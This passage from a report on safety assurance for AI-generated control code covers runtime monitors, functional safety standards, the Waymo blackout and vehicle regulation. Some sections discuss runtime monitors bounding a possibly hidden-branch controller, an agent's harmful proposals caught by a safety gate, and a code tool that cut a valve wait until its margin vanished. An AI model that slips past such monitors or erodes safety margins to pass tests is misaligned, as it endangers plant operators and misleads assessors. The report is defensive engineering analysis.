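The level can also rise by $r\Delta$ before the next check, so the monitor has to switch earlier. It leaves the main controller in charge only while

$$x + r\,(\Delta + t_c) < 90$$

The engineer measures a closing time of 2.0 seconds at 20 °C and adds half a second as a margin. With $t_c = 2.5$, the recoverable set ends at 80%, and the monitor switches at

$$90 - 4 \times (0.5 + 2.5) = 78\%$$

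It should return control only at a lower level, such as 70%, or the two controllers could keep alternating around 78%.

The rule keeps the tank below 90% regardless of how the main controller works, as long as the fill rate, closing time, checking interval and level reading are correct. The controller could be a large neural network or a program with a hidden branch.

Suppose the valve, like the one in the pump example, slows in cold oil and takes 3.5 seconds to close at −10 °C. The level is just under 78% at one check and just under 80% at the next, when the backup takes over. It then rises by another $4 \times 3.5 = 14$ points, to almost 94%. The monitor and the backup both worked as designed, but the rule used a closing time measured in a warm room. The half-second margin was enough only down to 10 °C. At −10 °C the recoverable set ends at 76%, and the monitor should have switched to the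 backup at 74%.

Assuming a very long closing time, such as 10 seconds, would make the monitor switch at 48%, so the main controller could never hold the tank at its usual 60%. The engineer could instead fit a position switch, time every closure and use the latest measurement plus a margin. Even then, the latest measurement before a freezing night may come from a mild afternoon.

### Results from aircraft and plants

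*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with the model used by Guardrails, a runtime assurance system, when it was tested on a modified F-16 fighter jet. The system's backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. During flight, Guardrails predicts what would happen if the backup took over immediately, and calculates $h$, the smallest margin to any limit during the turn. For the tank, $h$ would be $90 - x - r\,t_c$.

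Guardrails blends the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching abruptly:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Here $\beta$ determines how early the backup takes effect. With $\beta = 1$, the backup has about 14% of the control when the margin is 2 and full control when the margin is zero.

The team completed 14 test points in five flights in September 2024. The pilot tried to break the limits, but the aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace. The g-load, which measures the force on the pilot, exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The guardrails limited the commanded load and relied on a model in which the aircraft follows commands with a simple lag and can't overshoot. The real actuators were more complicated, so the measured load overshot. Singletary and colleagues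 suggest a larger margin or a better actuator model, and say that the safety assurances depend on the model.

These flights are good evidence that runtime assurance can work on a fast, full-size machine, but weaker evidence about AI, because the system supervised a human pilot. The system's developers also wrote the paper, and Singletary runs a company that develops products from this research.

Comparable field results for plants and power grids are hard to find. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) tests an AI agent that supervises the ordinary controllers of a simulated distillation process. In the main experiments, a safety gate corrected harmful proposals from the agent. A further test removed the more advanced control layer between the agent and the basic control loops. All 50 runs finished, but harmful proposals were no longer held back,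 even though the test covered only normal operating conditions.

### Comparing current conditions with the tested range

A different kind of monitor checks whether the plant is still in conditions that engineers have tested. If they have tested the valve program with oil between 5 and 30 °C, two lines are enough:

```
InTestedRange := (OilTemp >= 5.0) AND (OilTemp <= 30.0);
RunPump := CloseTimer.Q AND InTestedRange;
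```

At −10 °C the pump now stays off, although the three-second wait is still too short. The engineer only had to know the coldest temperature in the tests, not that oil thickens in the cold. That temperature has to come from a test in which oil that cold moved a real valve, not from a forced sensor reading.

The monitor also blocks starts between 0 and 5 °C, which would have been safe. In some plants, stopping is dangerous, for example if the pump supplies cooling water. There, the monitor has to hand over to another controller. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, recommends thresholds for returning to non-AI control.

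Checking each quantity separately can miss an untested combination. Suppose engineers tested a newly serviced valve at 5 °C and one that had closed 100,000 times since its last service at 30 °C. The second valve at 5 °C is within both ranges, but nobody has tested it there. A better monitor measures the distance from the current conditions $z$ to the nearest test $z^{(i)}$:

$$d(z) = \min_i \max_j \frac{|z_j - z^{(i)}_j|}{s_j}$$

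The scale $s_j$ is the largest difference in quantity $j$ that engineers consider harmless. With scales of 5 °C and 20,000 closures, the worn valve at 5 °C has a distance of 5 from both tests. A distance above 1 should trigger a warning.

Neither version can detect a change that no sensor measures. The original valve program had no oil thermometer. Even if the plant has one, it may be in a heated cabinet at 15 °C while the oil in an outdoor pipe is at −10 °C. The number of closures is only a rough measure of wear, since dirty oil can wear out a valve much sooner.

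Measuring the effect instead of the cause often helps. In tests down to 5 °C, the valve never took longer than 2.75 seconds to close. A position switch can reveal when it takes longer than that, whether the cause is cold, wear or something nobody considered. The warning comes only once the valve is already slow, so the program must also be able to hold the pump back at that moment.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

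On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and disabled many of its traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm its decision.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco outage. But the outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog delayed some replies and added to the congestion. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) describes cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way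 to a fire, and Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. Service resumed the next day.

Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how long the cars took. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day, and about 60 cars that people had to move by hand. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest long stops were common.

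Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals, and the company says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. The new condition was the number of cars needing help at once. As a hypothetical example, suppose remote staff can answer 30 requests a minute. If 20 arrive each minute, there is hardly any wait. If 40 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute, and after an hour a new request waits 20 minutes. A test with one car and an available staff member wouldn't reveal this delay, and a car's own sensors can't measure how many other cars are waiting.

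Fortune (2025) reports that automated cars generally stop as a backup when their software can't determine with confidence how to proceed. This may be reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but many stopped cars can block a city's emergency vehicles.

Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark signals more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and keep updating its training for emergency crews. The update should reduce requests, though Waymo's account includes no test results for it. Cyprus Mail quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, who wants the federal government to ensure there are also backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

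The cars have since had trouble in other unusual conditions. They ran out of battery power in holiday traffic in San Francisco, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). In November 2026, several stalled on flooded streets there, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Information about power cuts wouldn't have prevented either problem.

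### An independent safety function

A plant also needs protection in case the main controller, the monitor and the backup all fail. In the tank, the safety function provides this protection with a separate level switch and shut-off valve.

The language model that wrote the control program shouldn't also write the safety function. Working from the same specification, it could build the same warm-room closing time into both. Ariane 5's standby unit gave no protection because it ran the same program as the active one. For a simple tank, engineers can wire the level switch to a relay that closes the shut-off valve, with no program. If the safety function needs software, the control program should have no way to change the safety function's settings.

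The equipment has to be independent as well. Suppose the inlet valve sticks open and the safety function acts at 90%. If its shut-off valve also depends on the oil, it takes 2.0 seconds to close at 20 °C, and the level stops at 98%. At −10 °C it takes 3.5 seconds, enough for the level to reach 104%, so the tank overflows. A spring-closed valve that needs no oil and shuts in one second would stop the level at 94% at either temperature.

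An average failure rate can hide this kind of shared weakness. Suppose the control program lets the tank reach 90% once a year, and the safety function fails 2% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the tank overflows about once in 50 years. But if both fail only in freezing weather, the tank overflows about once a year.

To check for this, engineers can close the shut-off valve on a freezing day and time it.

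## What do standards and regulators require?

Rules for plants, grids and vehicles differ widely in the evidence they require about untested physical conditions, and few mention code written by a language model. For example, the main safety standard for process plants requires proof tests at planned intervals, such as closing a shut-off valve and timing it, but it doesn't require testing in freezing weather.

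### How functional safety standards work

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for it, and IEC 61511 adapts the same approach to process plants such as refineries. Regulators often treat both standards as good engineering practice, although neither is a law.

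The work starts with a hazard analysis. In one common method, a team goes through the plant part by part and combines each intended action with guide words such as "no", "more" and "late". For the valve and pump, "closes late" would prompt the team to ask what could slow the valve. They are more likely to catch the effect of cold oil at this stage than in most later checks of the program, provided that someone on the team knows about it.

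The team then works out how reliable each safety function has to be. Suppose failures of the ordinary control system bring the tank to 90% once a year, and the owner will accept one overflow in 500 years. The safety function may then fail in at most

$$\frac{1/500}{1} = 0.2\%$$

of the cases where the plant needs it. That figure falls in the second of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table gives the limits for functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, with two of the methods that IEC 61508 attaches to each level.

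| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Code coverage "highly recommended" | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1–10% | Every entry point | Another person |
| SIL 2 | 0.1–1% | Every statement | Another person |
| SIL 3 | 0.01–0.1% | Every branch | Another department |
| SIL 4 | 0.001–0.01% | Every condition (MC/DC) | Another organisation |

Developers must justify omitting a "highly recommended" method. The standard relies on such methods because testing alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates. But the coverage in the table measures only how much of the code is tested, so the valve program with the three-second wait reaches 100% even when it is tested only on a warm bench.

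For each safety function, IEC 61511 requires engineers to write down the environmental extremes the system is likely to meet, such as −10 °C, and how quickly the function must make the process safe, such as a closing time. The standard does not specify what percentage of the range of environmental conditions the tests must cover.

Most generated PLC code today is ordinary control logic, which these methods don't govern. Under IEC 61511, engineers can't assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they develop it to the safety standard. The safety function has to provide the rest of the required risk reduction. This limit is sensible for generated code because it doesn't depend on judging how good the code is.

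### Qualify the tool or verify what it wrote

If a language model writes the safety function itself, engineers can either show that the tool is trustworthy, which is called tool qualification, or verify each program as if a person had written it.

IEC 61508 classifies development tools by the harm their errors could do. A text editor is in the lowest class. Test tools are in the middle class, because a faulty one can miss a defect but can't create one. Compilers and code generators are in the highest class because their errors can end up in the running program, and a language model that writes Structured Text belongs in that class for the same reason. Developers who use a tool in this class need evidence from both past successful use and validation that it does what its documentation specifies. Without that evidence, they have to control the tool's errors in some other way.

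ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, makes the second option more explicit. Developers consider whether a tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely they are to catch it. If they can justify high confidence in catching such errors, the tool needs no qualification. Similarly, aviation's DO-178C requires qualification only if a tool replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output.

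The first difficulty in qualifying a language model is that it has no specification comparable to a compiler's. The definition of Structured Text determines what a compiled program must do, but a request such as "Close the valve, then start the pump" has many acceptable translations and many dangerous ones, and it doesn't specify which are acceptable.

Developers usually build randomness into language models, according to the guidance from CISA and its partners, so the same request can produce different programs. With some models, an engineer can store a fixed copy and turn the randomness off. This makes errors repeatable but no less likely, and a small change in the request's wording can still produce a different program.

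A record of successful use in one application is also weak evidence for another, so a thousand good conveyor programs do little to show that a model can write a good burner program. IEC 61508 also requires developers to qualify each new version of a tool, while suppliers of language models may replace a version within months. And the record so far is too poor to support the argument, since even GPT-5.5 failed often in PLCWorld.

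The remaining option is to verify the output. Engineers trace each part of the program to a requirement, review, analyse and test the program, and submit the evidence to an independent assessor. They can use automatic tools for much of this, and a compiler or model checker is far easier to qualify than a language model because it has a specification.

Treating the program as if a person had written it has limits. An assessor can ask a human programmer where a three-second figure came from and learn that it was measured in a warm room, but a language model may invent an answer. IEC 61508 also requires the people responsible to be competent for the job, and in practice that responsibility moves to the engineer who accepts the code. If the model writes in a day what used to take a month, that engineer may have to review it much faster than before.

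IEC 61511 has simpler rules for PLC programs written in restricted languages such as ladder diagrams, but its restricted languages don't include Structured Text, the PLC language that AI models are most often asked to write. Safety functions written in Structured Text must therefore meet the more demanding software requirements of IEC 61508.

### Plants

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely covers AI. It advises against using AI to correct faults in safety systems at SIL 2 and above, but this advice applies to AI running in the plant, not AI that writes code beforehand.

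ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) was the first international document to connect functional safety and AI in general terms. It covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps to design and develop safety functions, such as a language model that writes shutdown logic. It also sorts AI technologies by whether developers can apply existing safety standards to them without additional measures, only with such measures, or not at all. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it describes methods but doesn't require them.

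A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation and will contain requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. According to *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, Part 2 covers the same three uses, the last of which is using AI to "design, develop and verify" safety functions. That would include a language model that writes the tests. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*. Plant owners therefore can't yet count on a finished set of requirements.

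In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies state that current international AI standards are broadly designed for office and business computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

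The guidance recommends starting on dedicated test equipment, first with simple, low-fidelity tests that are quick to repeat, then with more realistic ones that include hardware in the loop. Operators should continue testing in the working plant only after enough of these tests. The guidance adds that virtual controllers can speed up testing "when physical effects do not need modelling". The valve program does need testing against physical effects, so a virtual controller alone would not be enough.

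Where AI actively updates control logic, the agencies recommend points at which a person has to intervene. The trigger can be a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state. Operators should also be able to return to non-AI control. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions.

The guidance is voluntary and sets no figure for test coverage. It deals mainly with AI that runs alongside the plant, so it gives little help to an engineer who used a language model to write the control code but doesn't run the model in operation. But its sequence of tests suits such code equally well. The NSA (2025), one of the agencies, says AI should be used only where clear benefits outweigh the risks, and this principle applies to both uses.

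### Grids

Grid rules govern how a power plant behaves, whether a person or an AI wrote its software. IEEE 2800, a 2022 standard for large solar, wind and battery plants, requires them to stay connected through sudden phase jumps of up to 25 degrees, the kind of event that inverters misread during the Blue Cut Fire. The standard is binding only if a regulator or grid operator adopts it. PRC-029-1, a mandatory NERC standard that US regulators approved in July 2025, took effect in October 2026. It requires inverter-based plants to stay connected through specified voltage and frequency disturbances, with exemptions for some older plants whose hardware can't comply.

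A manufacturer can meet much of this with bench tests. The grid rules also include a more unusual duty to keep comparing models with real equipment. Under NERC's MOD-026-1, owners of large generating plants must check their model of the voltage controls against a recorded response, normally every ten years. MOD-033-2 requires grid planners to compare their model of the whole system with its actual behaviour at least every two years. Two newer standards, PRC-028-1 and PRC-030-1, cover recording disturbances at inverter plants and investigating unexpected changes in their output.

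This is direct evidence about conditions that no bench test produced, and few other industries are legally required to collect it. But ten years is a long interval for software that a language model can revise in an afternoon. If a change alters the plant's response, the owner has 180 days under MOD-026-1 to supply new model data or a plan to verify the model, so planners could work with an outdated model for half a year.

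The Odessa disturbances exposed this kind of gap. In 2023 the US energy regulator ordered NERC to write new standards for inverters, including rules on sharing data and validating models, the last of which are due by November 2026. Recordings will still show only faults that have happened, but the requirement to keep checking models gives planners a way to find out that one is wrong.

### Vehicles

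ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults, such as a failed chip or a programming error. A car can also be dangerous when everything works as designed, as when a Waymo car detected floodwater and drove on. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases. It sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether developers know about them, and aims to reduce the hazardous ones, both known and unknown. Developers look for the unknown ones with methods such as random tests and long road trials, and set their own targets for when to stop.

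Of the standards described here, ISO 21448 comes closest to the problem of the valve in the cold, because the valve program also works as specified. The standard requires developers to search for the unknown condition, but it can't guarantee that they will find it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI inside vehicles, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians, but gives no specific guidance on development tools that use AI. If a language model writes the code for a brake controller, developers still have to use the tool rules in ISO 26262.

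In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their virtual test tools are credible and monitor performance after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One version of the rules, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, can also serve countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

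Regulation 185 contains the most explicit coverage requirement in any of the three sectors. As quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, manufacturers have to give the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD is the operational design domain. Assessors consider the combined coverage from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the evidence has to include conditions at and beyond the boundaries of the domain. Foretellix sells software that measures coverage, so it has an interest in presenting the requirement as demanding. Its claim that miles driven are not evidence goes too far, because assessors do consider road tests.

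The manufacturer chooses the measure and the target. The draft technical regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the forum's working group on automated driving, explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, argument and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests (session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A manufacturer could therefore still raise its figure by using wider speed bands or leaving out snow, unless the assessor objects.

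The European Commission has proposed judging coverage by a combination of the operating environment, the driving skills tested, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the Commission acknowledges in a footnote to the proposal that none of the four is enough by itself. The interpretation of the rules was still developing in late 2026, when the agenda for the forum's November session included a guidance document covering safety cases and test environments, among other subjects (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

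Accounts differ on when the rules apply. UN News expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption, while Foretellix gives January 2027 for Regulation 185. The later date is more plausible because the UN received the draft regulation on 28 July 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026), and the underlying treaty normally gives governments six months to object. The technical regulation has no direct effect in the United States because each country has to take it through its own process, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy it into law.

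### Testing the simulator

The EU has had detailed rules on simulators for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The original text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to document:

- the assumptions in the model and the limitations that follow from them
- the scenarios in which they compared the simulator with reality, and the limits of each parameter
- why the remaining difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for the purpose of the test
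- which parameters affect the results most
- how uncertainty in the data, the parameters and the structure of the model affects the results.

If the uncertainty is large, the manufacturer must add safety margins. The approving authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests.

These rules would probably have exposed the valve problem. They would have required an engineer to state that the simulated valve always closes in 2.0 seconds, that this time was measured in a warm room, and that closing time has a large effect on the result. No law sets a comparable test for PLC benches, but a plant owner could adopt this one almost unchanged.

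One requirement is that the comparison scenarios be sufficient for the simulator to "perform in the same manner" in scenarios outside them. Without further knowledge of the physics, no set of comparisons can establish this for conditions where nobody has measured how much the simulator differs from the vehicle.

The EU also collects evidence from vehicles in service. Manufacturers must report serious crashes without delay, and any operation outside a vehicle's design domain within a month. Each year they must show that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before sale. The European Commission amended the regulation in 2026, partly to revise its definition of automated valet parking.

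Regulators haven't agreed on replacing physical tests with simulation in other UN vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop on the idea left open how to set credibility levels, how to handle uncertainty and how large the safety margins should be.

### Safety cases

The UN rules require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For the valve program, the main claim would be that the pump never runs while the valve is open. This depends on the program always waiting three seconds, which a model checker can prove. It also depends on the valve always closing within three seconds, and the only evidence for that is a measurement at 20 °C. Writing out the argument makes it easy to see that evidence is missing for other temperatures.

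AMLAS, a method by Hawkins and colleagues, builds the safety case for trained components in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument, and developers can return to an earlier stage if they find a problem later. The requirements for a trained component may be less demanding if a conventional component backs it up.

AMLAS explicitly assumes that the safety requirements given to the trained component are correct, and leaves their justification to the safety case for the whole system. A requirement based on a warm-room measurement can therefore pass through all six stages. The method also focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, so it is only a partial guide for controllers trained by trial and error, like the one at Yokkaichi.

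A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but in his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. A language model can write a fluent safety case in minutes, which makes it more important that someone independent looks for what is missing.

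### The EU's AI and machinery laws

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Its provider must manage its risks, test and document it, and monitor it in use. Its training and test data must take account of the place and setting where it will work, so a controller for a Finnish heating network should have data from Finnish winters, although the Act doesn't set a percentage for how much of the data must come from such conditions.

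These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

A trained neural network that shuts off a gas main would probably count as a safety component under the Act, and therefore as high-risk. A Structured Text program written by a language model probably wouldn't count as an AI system, because once installed it follows fixed rules and infers nothing. This is uncertain because the Act's preamble excludes software whose rules come "solely" from people, and here a language model wrote them. On the more likely reading, the Act would not cover the generated program, even though it could perform the same shutdown function as the neural network and depend on the same warm-room measurement.

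The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires control systems to withstand the stresses of operation and external influences, including foreseeable attacks, regardless of who wrote the software. Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning need an assessment by an outside body, though it isn't obvious whether that includes a network whose weights stay fixed after training. The regulation also requires a log of the safety software versions installed after sale, which must be available for five years after each upload. Like the AI Act, it sets no figure for test coverage.

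### Is it enough to verify the product?

Grid rules largely ignore how a manufacturer produced the software, and there is a good argument for extending this approach to all generated code. Identical programs will do the same thing to the same valve, whether a person or a language model wrote them. Rules about particular models would soon be out of date. Engineers edit generated drafts, so the boundary between human and AI code is often unclear, and strict rules for AI code would give them a reason to hide where it came from.

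This argument does not settle the question because verification is incomplete. For the same reason, functional safety standards have always controlled the development process as well as the result.

The history of a program also affects how much its test results mean. Suppose test conditions vary at random, and a faulty program has a 1% chance of passing. If a tool generates 200 such programs, each with an independent chance of passing, the probability that at least one gets through is

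$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%$$

The report for that program looks the same as the report for one that passed at the first attempt. An assessor who knows about the other 199 attempts can demand a new test under conditions the tool was not given. An assessor who sees the list of revisions for the valve program, whose wait a tool had cut to 2.1 seconds, can do the same, because the list would show the margin disappearing.

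Records can also show that one language model wrote the program, its tests and the safety function, which an assessor may be unable to tell from the code. If someone later discovers that a model tends to misread feedback signals, as in the handover program, owners with records can find the affected controllers. Controlling who can change the model, the prompts and the code may be one of the few defences, besides reading the program, against a hidden trigger that no bench condition activates.

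Controls on how code is generated can go too far. Approving a language model gives little assurance about the next program it writes, and an assessor who relies on that approval may check the program less carefully. There is a stronger case for keeping records of the model and version, the specification and prompts, the tests available to the tool, the number of versions it tried, and the changes people made. Much of this is already in the tool's logs. An owner may only need to store these records for ordinary control behind an independent trip, but for a safety function the assessor should read them before deciding which tests to repeat.
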